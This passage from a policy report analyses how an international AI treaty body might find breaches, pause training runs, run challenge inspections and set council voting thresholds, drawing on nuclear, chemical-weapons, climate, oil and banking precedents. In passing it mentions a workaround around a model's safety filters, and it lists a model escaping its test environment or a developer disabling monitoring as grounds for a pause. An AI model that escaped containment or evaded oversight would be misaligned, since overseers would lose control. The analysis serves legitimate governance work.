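The secretariat would ask the government to explain what the chips were doing. The government might produce logs from a commercial chatbot, or say that the site is military and refuse to discuss it.

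A finding of breach applies the treaty to the facts. Inspectors could find that the state failed to declare a cluster, which requires only counting the chips, or that it allowed a prohibited run, which requires the logs or the trained model. As a penalty, the state might then have to give up the chips, lose voting rights or face sanctions.

### The atomic agency and Iran

The IAEA lets its staff report suspected breaches without asking governments first. Under its statute, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), inspectors must report any non-compliance to the director-general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The board calls on the state to remedy any breach "which it finds to have occurred" and reports it to the UN Security Council. The board makes this finding by a majority of the governors present and voting.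 The general conference of all members can suspend a member's rights with two-thirds of the votes, but only for persistent violations.

The statute also makes inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance", so it could support a larger role for the staff. In practice the IAEA board makes the formal finding, though sometimes it adds little to what the staff have concluded. Before the board voted on Iran in June 2025, the director-general had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places. The board then found in its resolution that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance.

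Nineteen of the 35 governors voted for the finding and eleven abstained, while China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). China has no veto on the board, so it could not block the finding.

However, the process was slow. The board had passed five resolutions since June 2020 urging Iran to cooperate. It then put off reporting the breach to the Security Council, which required a separate resolution, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. The board passed that resolution in September 2026, fifteen months after the finding, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. China again voted against it. Sanctions remain unlikely because Russia and China can veto them in the Security Council, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the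 U.N. Security Council* (2026).

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the day after the June 2025 finding. Rumours of an attack were circulating before the vote (UN Geneva, 2025), so the finding probably did not cause it. But an agency cannot assume that governments will treat a finding as only a legal opinion. An agency can also lose access by pressing a state. When the board demanded full cooperation in November 2025, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

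### Chemical weapons in Syria

Staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can name the government responsible for an attack. Member states gave them this power in June 2018, by 82 votes to 24, after Russia vetoed the renewal of an earlier investigation that the organisation had run with the UN. In April 2020 the investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the town of Lataminah in March 2017. They published this conclusion without a vote by governments.

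The organisation's Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons, and Syria missed the deadline. On 21 April 2021 the conference of member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, as SpaceWar reported. Syria could no longer vote, stand for the council or hold office. It was the first suspension since the organisation began work in 1997, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021).

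Syria was allowed to vote on its own suspension. It voted against, as did China and Syria's allies Russia and Iran. The motion needed two-thirds of the 102 votes cast for or against, which is 68, and it passed easily with 87. If the rule had required two-thirds of all 193 members, the motion would have needed 129 votes and fallen 42 short. Governments that abstained or stayed away would then have helped block the suspension without having to vote against it.

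Russia later complained in the Security Council that the vote had broken a long practice of consensus, according to the United Nations. It also blocked tougher measures against Syria in the Council. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) concludes from these cases that such agencies are useful for verifying facts, but that enforcement depends on the major powers. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the organisation had not opened an official investigation when Wasil wrote that November. The votes on Iran and Syria are therefore weak evidence that a majority would find the United States or China in breach.

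### The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, came closest to a default rule for findings of breach. Its enforcement branch had ten members with legal experience, who served as individuals rather than as government representatives. Under UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), if the members could not reach consensus, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of those from developing countries.

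The accused government could see the evidence, call experts and argue its case at a hearing. If it did not answer a preliminary finding within ten weeks, the finding became final. The whole procedure could take about eight months, but disputes over a state's right to trade emissions credits followed a faster one.

The branch's decisions took effect without a vote by governments. A state could appeal to the meeting of all the parties within 45 days, but only against a decision about its emissions target and only if it believed the procedure had been unfair. The decision stood during the appeal, and only a three-quarters majority of the governments voting could overturn it. Even then, they had to send the case back to the branch rather than substitute their own verdict, as UNFCCC's *Procedural requirements and the scope and content of applicable law* (2011) explains. According to the Climate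 Action Network (2021), the right of appeal was a concession to developing countries, including China, which did not want the branch to be completely independent of governments.

Croatia brought the first appeal in January 2010. The branch had found in November 2009 that Croatia had claimed too large an emissions allowance, and had immediately suspended it from carbon trading. Governments discussed the appeal in December 2010 but did not decide it, partly because the rules left it unclear whether a state could appeal against this kind of decision. Croatia withdrew the appeal in August 2011, submitted a plan to fix the problem and regained its trading rights in February 2012, according to UNFCCC's *Informal information note by the secretariat* (2012). The finding stayed in force for more than a year while governments were deadlocked over the appeal. If it had been wrong, Croatia would have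 lost over two years of trading with no effective remedy.

Eleven states came before the branch, including Greece, Canada and Liechtenstein, according to the UNFCCC's list of cases. The United States never ratified the protocol and China had no emissions target under it, so the branch could not judge either country's emissions. Canada was likely to miss its target and withdrew from the protocol weeks before the last useful date, according to Climate Home News' *Why it’s wrong to label the Kyoto Protocol a disaster*. All 36 countries that stayed met their targets, according to *Final Kyoto analysis shows 100% compliance* (2016), though the recession after 2008 made this easier. The branch therefore never had to penalise a large economy for missing its target.

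### Article XI of the November draft

Under Article XI of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a member that suspects another of breaking the treaty must notify the accused state, the director-general and the council. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the dispute continues, the council can ask the technical body to gather documents and recommend a solution. Only the council can determine that a state broke the treaty. It can then require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes.

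A finding of breach presumably needs consensus, so neither the United States nor China can be formally found in breach unless its own government agrees. Each can also shield a partner. If the warehouse stood in a country that depended on China, China could block the finding however strong the evidence. A state that neither power wanted to protect would have no way to appeal a finding against it.

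A state that blocks a finding can still be attacked, because Article XII lets any member take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" without waiting for a finding, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues hope that Article XI's deadlines are short enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they act. This is plausible when the accused is a third country, but the United States would have little reason to wait for a ruling on China, because China could block it.

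Article II increases the danger by presuming that any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits is aimed at superintelligence. A finding that the warehouse exceeded the training ceiling would therefore nearly justify an attack on it.

### Barring the accused from the vote

If a two-member council barred the accused state from voting, that state's main rival would be the only judge. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept that, so excluding the accused state requires a larger council.

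The effect of barring the accused state from voting depends on how the council counts votes. If a finding needs eight votes in favour on the fifteen-member council used earlier, barring the accused changes nothing, because it would not have voted for the finding anyway. If the finding needs only a majority of votes cast, a tie of seven to seven becomes seven to six and the finding passes. If the finding stands by default and eight votes can overturn it, barring the accused raises the number of other members it needs on its side from seven to eight.

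It would be unfair to bar the accused state from voting but let its accuser vote. The treaty could also bar the government that brought the complaint, but a rival could avoid this by giving its evidence to the secretariat and letting the secretariat bring the case. When the accused is the United States or China, it would be simpler to bar both countries. The other thirteen members would decide, with seven votes making a majority. This would remove the two most obvious conflicts of interest, though allies of either power could still vote for political reasons.

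The treaty should specify in advance which states are barred from deciding a case, because governments might not step aside voluntarily. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes, but members have mostly ignored the rule. If the accusation concerned a warehouse that an American company ran in another country, the treaty should bar both the United States and the host. The Kyoto Protocol's rules made the accused government leave while the enforcement branch decided, but did not explicitly stop branch members from judging their own countries.

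### The case for default findings, and its limits

If findings took effect by default, an accused state and its allies could not block a well-supported case. Even modest action can fail when it needs broad agreement. Kyoto's second branch mostly gave advice and help, yet it could not decide whether to take up a complaint by South Africa, acting for the developing countries, that fifteen industrialised states had reported late (Manguiat 2020). The World Trade Organization avoids this problem by adopting rulings on trade disputes automatically unless every member objects.

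The main argument against default findings is that a prohibited run is hard to prove and a mistake could start a conflict. Much of the evidence would come from intelligence agencies, and the secretariat might not be able to check it. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying partly on an informant whose account was false. A month later the IAEA told the council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The IAEA could expose the forgery because it had the documents, but the United States and its allies still invaded Iraq.

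The November draft makes good evidence harder to obtain in the most important cases. Because the technical body must pass everything it receives to both powers, an American agency that reported a hidden Chinese site would also show China its evidence. The American agency might therefore hand over only a summary, or nothing.

Using the earlier illustrative numbers, suppose the secretariat is right eight times out of ten about prohibited runs and an override undoes none of the harm from a wrong finding. A default rule is then better only if a wrong finding does less than twice as much damage as losing a correct one. A wrong finding that could lead to air strikes would probably exceed that limit. A finding is also less urgent than stopping a dangerous run. If the agency can halt the run under its emergency powers, governments can take several weeks to decide whether the state broke the treaty.

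Requiring a positive vote will sometimes let a guilty state escape a formal finding. But if the secretariat's report of facts is already public, other governments can still respond with their own sanctions or export controls.

### Late paperwork

Suppose a university declares a cluster of twenty H100s three weeks late. This is also a breach, since the limit for undeclared clusters is sixteen. But the secretariat can prove it from its own register, and the state can fix it by filing a form. If the secretariat is right about such cases 99 times out of 100, a default rule is better unless a wrong finding does about 89 times as much damage as losing a correct one.

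Under the Kyoto Protocol, reporting faults had lighter consequences than missed targets. A state with faulty reports received a public declaration of non-compliance and had to submit a plan within three months. A state that exceeded its emissions target would have lost 1.3 tonnes of its next allowance for every excess tonne, and could not have sold credits. In 2016 the branch took up Ukraine's failure to produce a required report. Ukraine submitted a plan that year, and the branch resolved the case in 2017, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Ukraine under the Kyoto Protocol II*.

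An AI agency could make a similar distinction. If a declaration was still missing thirty days after the secretariat asked for it, a finding that the state had failed to declare could take effect by default. The state would then have to file the declaration and explain the delay. Unlike Croatia, it would not lose any rights automatically.

A state could try to pass off a serious breach as late paperwork. Once inspectors discovered the warehouse, for example, the state might quickly declare the 1,600 processors and blame a clerical error. The declaration should not end the inquiry into what the chips were used for in March. The state would face a default finding for the undeclared cluster and, if the evidence justified it, a vote on the prohibited run.

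### Which acts should need a vote

The report of facts should be final without a council vote. The accused government should have five days to comment. The secretariat would then send the report and the reply to every council member and publish both. The report should describe what happened without calling it a violation. Anything that outsiders cannot check, such as the former employee's account, should stay confidential unless the council votes to release it.

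A request for explanation should also be final without a vote, and the secretariat should be able to send one on its own initiative. Article XI provides only for member states to raise a concern. Five days is enough for a first reply, but a government may need thirty days to collect logs from a private company. If the government refuses to answer, the secretariat should report the refusal without treating it as proof of a violation.

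A finding of breach should take effect by default only for missing or late paperwork. A finding that a state allowed a prohibited run or deliberately hid chips should need a positive vote, with the accused state barred from voting. Such a finding should rest only on evidence that the accused state has seen and had a chance to answer. Inspectors could still use secret intelligence to decide where to look. If the vote fails, the report should stay on record, and any member should be able to reopen the case with new evidence.

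A penalty should need its own positive vote, again without the accused state. A threshold of two-thirds of the votes cast would match the rule for suspending a member of the atomic agency or the chemical weapons agency. Neither a finding nor a penalty should authorise the use of force. The treaty should drop the presumption that every unauthorised run is an attempt to build superintelligence. It should also let the council penalise a state for breaches committed before it withdrew, so that a government could not escape a case by leaving.

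## Emergency restrictions that apply first and are reviewed later

An emergency restriction can stop the dangerous activity while governments spend weeks deciding whether a state broke the treaty. Delay would make it less effective than it would any of the other four kinds of act, because a model may finish training or spread across the internet before the council meets. But a wrong order also does damage at once, and the secretariat is more likely to be wrong when it has had only hours to look at the evidence.

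An American order in June 2026 had both problems. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with filters that sent risky requests to a weaker one. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government pointed to a way around the filters but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a new filter that blocked the workaround.

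Criminals could have exploited the flaw during a month of debate if it was as dangerous as the government believed. If Anthropic was right, its customers lost a useful product for up to nineteen days with little benefit to anyone.

People often seem to fail to stop harmful AI systems. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reports of harm from AI, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents analyzed. However, because the data include only harmful incidents, they cannot show how often people stop a system that was doing no harm.

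### Four kinds of order

A pause on one training run is usually the easiest order to reverse, since the developer can restart from a saved copy. A temporary limit on a class of systems has wider effects. If attackers found a way to take over any agent built on a popular model and the secretariat ordered every company to switch those agents off, a hospital that uses them to schedule operations would lose them too. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with a button, with a process plant, which operators have to shut down in sequence. An order for a whole class of systems is more like shutting down the plant, and should give essential services time to switch to something else.

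An urgent inspection can prevent a state from hiding chips or deleting records, though it doesn't halt any activity by itself. Giving up hardware is hard to reverse with a later vote once inspectors have destroyed a company's processors or shipped them abroad.

The table applies the earlier formula for acts with provisional effect to show how much these differences matter. It assumes that half of *L*, the loss if a correct order fails, would occur in the first thirty days. The shares of *W*, the damage from a wrong order, are illustrative.

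| Order | Share of *W* in the first 30 days | Limit on *W*/*L* if half of orders are right | Limit if 3 in 10 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on one run | 10% | 5 | 2.1 |
| Limit on a class of systems | 30% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Destroying hardware | 100% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Even if seven in ten pause orders were false alarms, acting first would be better than waiting as long as *W* was less than about twice *L*. Orders to destroy hardware are different because the damage remains after the order expires.

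### The pause power in Article IV

In almost identical words, both treaty drafts let the agency order a pause in a training run, or in a class of runs, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the agency considers it safe to continue. Scher and colleagues give this power to the technical body. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives it to the agency as a whole and does not specify whether the secretariat or the council would issue the order. Neither draft defines "worrisome", sets an end date for the pause, or provides for a hearing or compensation.

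Under the September draft, a pause could last for years if the council were split, though a majority could presumably end it. Under the November draft, a pause could end within hours. For example, if the technical body paused an American company's run, the American government could use its veto to let the run resume.

Both versions of the power cover only training, so the agency could not use it against a model already on sale, as Fable 5 was. Article VII of the September draft adds another emergency stop. If the agency decides it cannot verify what a set of chips is doing, the owner must power them off, again with no end date. This could shut down a data centre whose owner had done nothing wrong, for instance if the agency's own monitoring equipment failed.

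A legal power to stop an AI system works only if someone has the technical means to stop it. Perez looked at cases where someone might have stopped an AI agent but did not, and found that they more often lacked the technical capacity than the legal authority. Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop a system at every site where someone could halt it. For training runs, the treaty could require each declared data centre to demonstrate once a year that it can save a copy of a model and halt the run within minutes. Agents that have already spread to other companies' servers are much harder to stop, and an order would have to reach the companies that host them as well as the developer.

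### Who can send inspectors to a suspected site

The drafts use different voting rules for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Two existing treaties offer other rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a 41-member council, and the treaty banning nuclear test explosions provides for a 51-member council.

Suppose the warehouse with 1,600 undeclared processors is in China, and the United States asks for an inspection. The table covers the case where both countries sit on the council and every member takes part.

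| Treaty | Rule | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| September draft | A majority must approve | The United States needs seven other votes out of fifteen members |
| November draft | The United States and China must both approve | China can refuse |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Three-quarters of all members can stop it within 12 hours | It goes ahead unless 31 of the other 39 members vote to stop it |
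| Nuclear test ban treaty | 30 members must approve within 96 hours | It needs 30 votes from the other 49 members |

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in the decision, and the council's discussions must not delay the inspectors. Nine governments could keep an inspection going by not voting to stop it. Scher and colleagues cite this treaty as their model for challenge inspections, but their November draft requires votes to approve an inspection instead of votes to stop one, so a single government can prevent an inspection by withholding its vote.

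The test ban treaty changes its default partway through an inspection. The Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) requires inspectors to send a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all members, 26 of the 51, votes within 72 hours to stop it. Drilling, which is more intrusive, needs 26 votes in favour. If the inspectors recommend ending the inspection, it ends unless two-thirds of the members object. As in the chemical weapons treaty, the two states in the dispute cannot vote.

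A nuclear test leaves traces that inspectors may still detect weeks later, so the test ban treaty can allow four days for a vote. A data centre operator can delete logs in minutes, yet both AI drafts give the host state 24 hours to grant access. Officials can meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving it, but this would not stop anyone inside from erasing a disk.

No government has used either inspection power. *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), from the chemical weapons agency OPCW, reports that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. The test ban treaty has not taken effect. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce it, says it still needs nine ratifications, and the European Leadership Network notes that the United States and China are among the missing countries. The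 treaty's inspectors have so far only practised in field exercises.

No government has requested a chemical weapons inspection, even though the voting rule strongly favours whoever asks. A more likely deterrent than the rule is that a request is a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. Governments have instead asked the chemical weapons agency for less formal missions, including to Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. An AI secretariat should therefore be able to start an inspection on its own evidence, without waiting for a government to make an accusation.

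The agency would also need to arrange practical details such as entry points and visas in advance, because a right to inspect within a day is of little use to inspectors who are waiting for a visa. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the chemical weapons treaty's 193 members had not told the OPCW which points of entry its inspectors should use, and 20 had given incomplete visa information or none.

Two other rules in both AI drafts could obstruct inspections. The inspected state must approve the inspectors, so it could reject everyone proposed unless it has accepted a list beforehand. Each country can also be subject to at most twenty challenge inspections a year. If inspections went ahead by default, a government friendly to the inspected state could use up that limit by requesting searches of twenty harmless buildings. Requests that the council later judges abusive should not count towards the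 limit. The chemical weapons treaty requires its council to consider whether a state that abuses the procedure should pay for the inspection.

The main objection to inspection by default is that inspectors might see military or commercial secrets. Splitting the inspection into two stages would greatly reduce this risk. On the first day, inspectors would count the chips and copy the logs into sealed storage without reading them. They would read the logs later only if the host agreed or the council voted to allow it. This would preserve the evidence while giving a government with a legitimate secret time to argue its case.

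### Oil shortages and failing banks

The International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of oil-consuming countries formed after the 1973 oil embargo, has an emergency procedure set out in its founding agreement (available on Likumi.lv, a Latvian legal database). The procedure begins when the IEA's secretariat finds that the group's oil supply has fallen, or is likely to fall, by at least 7% of its normal consumption. Every member must then cut its consumption by 7% and share the available oil. If the shortfall reaches 12%, the required cut rises to 10%.

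After the secretariat reports such a shortfall, a committee has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report to the governing board. The board then has 48 hours to meet and 48 more to decide. If it does nothing, the measures count as confirmed, and members have fifteen days to carry them out. Governments can block the measures only by a special majority, which is harder to reach than an ordinary one, but an ordinary majority can reverse that decision later.

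The agreement also lets members bypass a secretariat that is too cautious. If the secretariat does not make a finding within 72 hours of a member's request, the member can take the case to governments, which can start the measures by ordinary majority. The secretariat's finding that a shortage has eased also ends the measures by default. An AI treaty could copy both rules, but it would need shorter deadlines, because the four 48-hour steps take up to eight days and 1,600 H100s could finish a run at the training ceiling in about a week.

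Between 1974 and 2024, the IEA never activated this oil-sharing system. Sweden asked for help under it in 1979 without success. In later crises, including those of 1991, 2005, 2011 and 2022, governments agreed to release oil from their reserves instead. The default rule therefore has no record of working in a real emergency. It may still have encouraged governments to agree on milder measures, but that is hard to prove.

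European governments have used their emergency procedure for failing banks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 806/2014* (2014) created a board that can write off a bank's shares and debts and sell the business before it collapses. Under the original regulation, the board's plan could take effect only if neither the European Commission nor the Council of the European Union objected within 24 hours. The Commission had the first 12 hours to propose that the Council object because the plan was not in the public interest. A simple majority of governments in the Council could then block it. The institution that objected had to give reasons, and if the Commission wanted changes, the board had eight hours to make them.

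On 6 June 2017, the European Central Bank declared that Spain's Banco Popular was failing or likely to fail. Overnight, the EU's Single Resolution Board wiped out the investments of the bank's shareholders and some of its bondholders, and sold the bank to Banco Santander for one euro. The Commission endorsed the plan the next morning, the Council did not object, and the branches opened as usual. The EU used the procedure again in 2022 for the Croatian and Slovenian subsidiaries of Russia's Sberbank.

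The Banco Popular case is weaker evidence for default rules than the 24-hour deadline suggests. In June 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that investors had to challenge the Commission's endorsement, because the endorsement gave the plan legal effect. The plan could take effect without a response from governments, but it needed the Commission's approval. The case is better evidence that a prepared institution can review a complicated order overnight. The sale was irreversible, which would normally be a good reason to wait for a vote. The EU accepted that risk because a disorderly collapse would have been irreversible too. Stopping a training run seldom requires a choice between two irreversible outcomes.

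### A timetable for one pause

Suppose a company is training a model on 1,600 H100s. An early version solves 80 of 100 hacking tasks, above the council's danger threshold of 75, and the director-general orders a pause. The timetable below gives governments thirty days, the same period the drafts allow for urgent threshold changes.

| Time | What happens | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The director-general signs an order that names the model, the evidence and the conditions for ending the pause. The developer saves a copy and stops the run. | Inspectors at the site cut power to the chips |
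| Hour 24 | Three reviewers who did not work on the order hear the developer and its government. They can narrow the order or end it. | The order lapses |
| Day 7 | Different staff repeat the tests and send a report to every council member | The order lapses |
| Day 30 | The council has voted on whether to extend the pause for a fixed period | The order expires |

If the developer or its government causes a delay, for example by refusing access to the model, the order should stay in force until day 30. The vote should automatically go on the council's agenda for day 28, so that no government can prevent the vote by keeping it off the agenda.

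The standard of evidence should rise with time. To impose a pause at hour 0, the secretariat should need reasonable grounds for suspicion, based on at least one recorded test, log or other specific piece of evidence. By day 7, it should have to show that the danger is more likely real than not. Intelligence that the secretariat cannot check could therefore justify only the first week of a pause. An extension beyond day 30 should require clear evidence as well as a vote, because the secretariat will have had time to find that evidence.

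The council should define the grounds for a pause beforehand, much as the oil agreement specifies a 7% shortfall. The grounds could include a test score above a set level, a model getting out of its test environment, or a developer disabling the agency's monitoring. With written grounds, the secretariat could not justify a pause merely by calling a model "worrisome". A list will never cover every danger, so the director-general could also order a pause over an unlisted one. That order should expire on day 7 unless the council approves it.

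The June order against Anthropic would have gone differently under these rules. The government would have had to explain the danger in writing, and Anthropic could have argued after a day that the flaw was narrow. The reviewers could also have considered whether the company could exclude foreign users without shutting out everyone else. The order would have stated the conditions for lifting it, so Anthropic would have known from the start which flaw to fix. Perez surveyed forty AI laws and other governance documents and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could resume.

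### False alarms and repeated orders

On day 3, the staff repeating the tests find that the answers to many of the hacking tasks were in the model's training data. On new tasks, the model solves only 40 of 100. The secretariat should lift the pause at once, without waiting for the day 7 report or asking the council, and publish the correction. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, three idle days would have cost the company about $230,000.

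A director-general who expected to lose the vote might issue a new order on day 30. Twelve orders in a row would stop a run for 360 days without the council's approval. The treaty should therefore forbid a second order on the same evidence. New evidence could justify another, but unless the council approves more, the orders against one model should total no more than, say, 45 days in a year.

The order should cover the model and every copy of it, wherever they are. If it named only the warehouse, the company could move the saved copy to another data centre and continue there. The secretariat should not be able to pause "all runs above 10²³ FLOP", because that would lower the training ceiling for everyone without following the rules for doing so. It should be able to pause a class of runs only if those runs share a danger, such as a training technique that has just produced an unsafe model.

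The hardest case is when the danger is real and the council is deadlocked, because the pause would expire on day 30 and the company could finish its model. This is a serious weakness, and if the agency's members cared only about preventing disasters, they would probably let the pause continue. But governments are much less likely to accept a secretariat that can stop a company indefinitely over the objections of half the council. Closer monitoring could at least continue by default, since it places little burden on the developer. Inspectors would then know if the model became more dangerous, which could justify a new order.

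### A developer that cannot restart

A saved copy of the model does not help a company that cannot afford to finish training it. Suppose a start-up spends about $540,000 to rent 400 H100s for four weeks, enough for one run at the training ceiling. The secretariat pauses the run after two weeks, and the rental ends during the pause, with the model half trained. The start-up cannot pay the additional $270,000 needed to finish, so it closes.

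If the technical review finds no danger, the agency should pay the $270,000, even if the director-general acted reasonably. The company bore the cost of a precaution that protected everyone. Compensation should cover direct costs such as chip rental and wages but not lost profits, since nobody can say what an unfinished model would have earned. A developer that hid relevant information should receive nothing. Nor should a developer be compensated if the danger was real, even if the council deadlocked and the order expired.

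Prompt payment matters for a small company, so the agency could advance the cost of another two weeks' rental after the day 7 report and settle the final amount later. Banco Popular's investors waited almost three years after the sale for a decision. In March 2020 the bank board decided that they were owed nothing, because a valuation had found that they would have done no better in an ordinary insolvency. An AI agency could similarly ask how much better off the developer would have been without the pause.

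Compensation is affordable under the drafts' training ceiling because lawful runs are small, but it would be far more expensive for an agency that supervised larger models. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP could occupy 160,000 H100s, and leaving them idle for thirty days would cost about $230 million at the same rental price. The developer could reduce this by using the chips for other work during the pause, and the treaty should deduct whatever the developer earned or could easily have earned from that work. The money should come from a separate fund financed by all members. If it came from the secretariat's own budget, the director-general might hesitate to order a necessary pause.

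### What each order should require

A pause on one training run should take effect provisionally for thirty days. The council should be able to end it sooner by an override vote, but no single government should have that power. A decision to lift a pause should be final without a council vote.

A temporary limit on a class of systems should also take effect provisionally, but for only seven days, because it harms more people who have done nothing wrong. It should exempt hospitals, power companies and other essential services until they can safely stop using the systems, unless the systems are endangering them.

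An urgent inspection should go ahead unless the council votes within twelve hours to stop it. The requesting and inspected states should be barred from that vote. This rule should apply only when waiting could let someone destroy evidence or continue a dangerous run. An inquiry into an incident that is over can wait for a vote. Reading sealed logs without the host's agreement should also require a vote of approval.

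Giving up hardware should always require a positive vote, held only after the council has found a breach, as both drafts provide. Until then, inspectors could seal the chips for the length of a pause. The rules on compensation should also require a positive vote, but individual payments should take effect by default so that a government could not delay a payment to a rival's company.

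## Override thresholds that give neither power a block of its own

The council needs a rule for how many votes it takes to end a pause or overturn any other default decision. If the number is too low, the United States or China can overturn a decision with a few reliable allies. If it is too high, the same bloc can keep a decision in force even when all the other members vote to overturn it.

The power to protect a decision from being overridden can matter just as much as a veto, though governments argue mostly about vetoes. Suppose the secretariat pauses a training run in China and the United States supports the pause. If the council cannot reach the override threshold without American votes, the United States can keep the pause in force even if every other government thinks it is a mistake.

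### Why two members are too few

The council in the November draft has two members, so the override threshold can only be one vote, which lets either government annul a decision by itself, or two votes, which lets either government by itself keep a decision from being annulled.

Unequal votes do not help. Suppose the United States had three votes and China two. With a threshold of three or less, the United States could annul a decision alone. With a threshold of four or five, it could protect a decision alone, because China's two votes would not be enough to annul it.

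The same is true of any rule that depends only on what the two governments want. Suppose the United States objects to a decision and China supports it. Either the decision falls and the United States has annulled it alone, or it stands and China has protected it alone. At least one government therefore has a block.

A third party therefore has to settle disagreements between the two powers. This could be an arbitrator whom both accept in advance, who would in effect hold a third vote, or it could be other governments. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may admit states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. With three independent members and a threshold of two, no member has a block of its own. But the third member would decide every dispute between the other two, and both would put it under great pressure. If it always sided with the United States, the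 pair would hold two of the three votes, and no threshold would work.

### Which thresholds work in a larger council

The derivation here is original and builds on the conditions for annulling and protecting alone given earlier. In a council of *n* members with one vote each, suppose the largest bloc has *M* members who always vote together. That bloc can neither annul nor protect alone when the override threshold *q* satisfies:

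*M* < *q* ≤ *n* − *M*

A whole-number threshold can fall within these limits only if the largest bloc has fewer than half the seats. Any threshold that works for the largest bloc also works for the smaller ones. There are *n* − 2*M* such thresholds. When two powers lead the two main blocs, this equals the number of uncommitted members minus the difference in size between the blocs. A council therefore has a workable threshold only if the number of uncommitted members is greater than that difference.

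*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* provides for fifteen seats. If the United States can rely on Britain, France and three elected members, and China can rely on Russia and two elected members, their blocs have six and four votes, and the other five members are uncommitted. The threshold must be at least seven, so that the American bloc cannot pass an override alone, and at most nine, so that the other nine members can pass one without it.

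The table shows how many uncommitted members each bloc would have to win over to overturn a decision that the other bloc supports. The percentages give the chance of success if each uncommitted member were equally likely to object or not, an assumption used only for illustration.

| Threshold | American bloc needs | Chinese bloc needs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 of 5 (97%) | 3 of 5 (50%) |
| 8 | 2 of 5 (81%) | 4 of 5 (19%) |
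| 9 | 3 of 5 (50%) | 5 of 5 (3%) |
| 10 | 4 of 5 (19%) | Impossible |

With a threshold of ten, a two-thirds majority, the American bloc could protect a decision from being overridden on its own, because China's bloc and all five uncommitted members have only nine votes. China's bloc could not do the same unless the threshold were at least twelve. The International Monetary Fund's threshold for approving amendments has a similar effect. Amendments need 85% of the votes, and Forethought notes that the United States is the only country with enough votes to block them by itself.

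Two blocs can have very unequal influence even when neither has a block. At every threshold in the table, the American bloc needs two fewer uncommitted votes than the Chinese one. Giving the blocs equal numbers of seats would remove this gap. If each bloc had five members and five other members were uncommitted, any threshold from six to ten would work, and at a threshold of eight each side would need three of the uncommitted votes.

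The blocs can also change, because half the elected seats come up for election each year under the September draft. If an American ally replaced one uncommitted member, the American bloc would grow to seven, and only a threshold of eight votes would work. If the bloc grew to eight, no threshold would work. A majority of all members is the safest threshold when nobody knows how the blocs will change, because it works whenever any threshold does. A bloc with fewer than half the seats can neither reach a majority nor prevent the others from reaching one.

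### Abstentions

The formula assumes that everyone votes. If two of the five uncommitted members abstain, China's side can get at most seven votes, its own four and the remaining three. That is enough to override a decision only if the threshold is seven, so at eight or nine the American bloc can block an override. The American side can still get nine votes, enough to meet any of the three thresholds.

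If the council expects up to *a* uncommitted members to abstain, the condition becomes *M* < *q* ≤ *n* − *M* − *a*. With six members in the largest bloc, a threshold of seven meets this condition for up to two abstentions, but no threshold meets it for three.

Smaller countries often have good reason to abstain when two great powers quarrel, and the powers' allies sometimes do too. South Korea, an American ally, abstained in a Security Council vote on Iran in September 2025 to encourage diplomacy, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

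The council could instead count only the votes cast. With two abstentions, seven of the thirteen votes would be a majority, and China's side could win. But if four uncommitted members abstained, the American bloc's six votes would be a majority of eleven, and the bloc could annul a decision alone.

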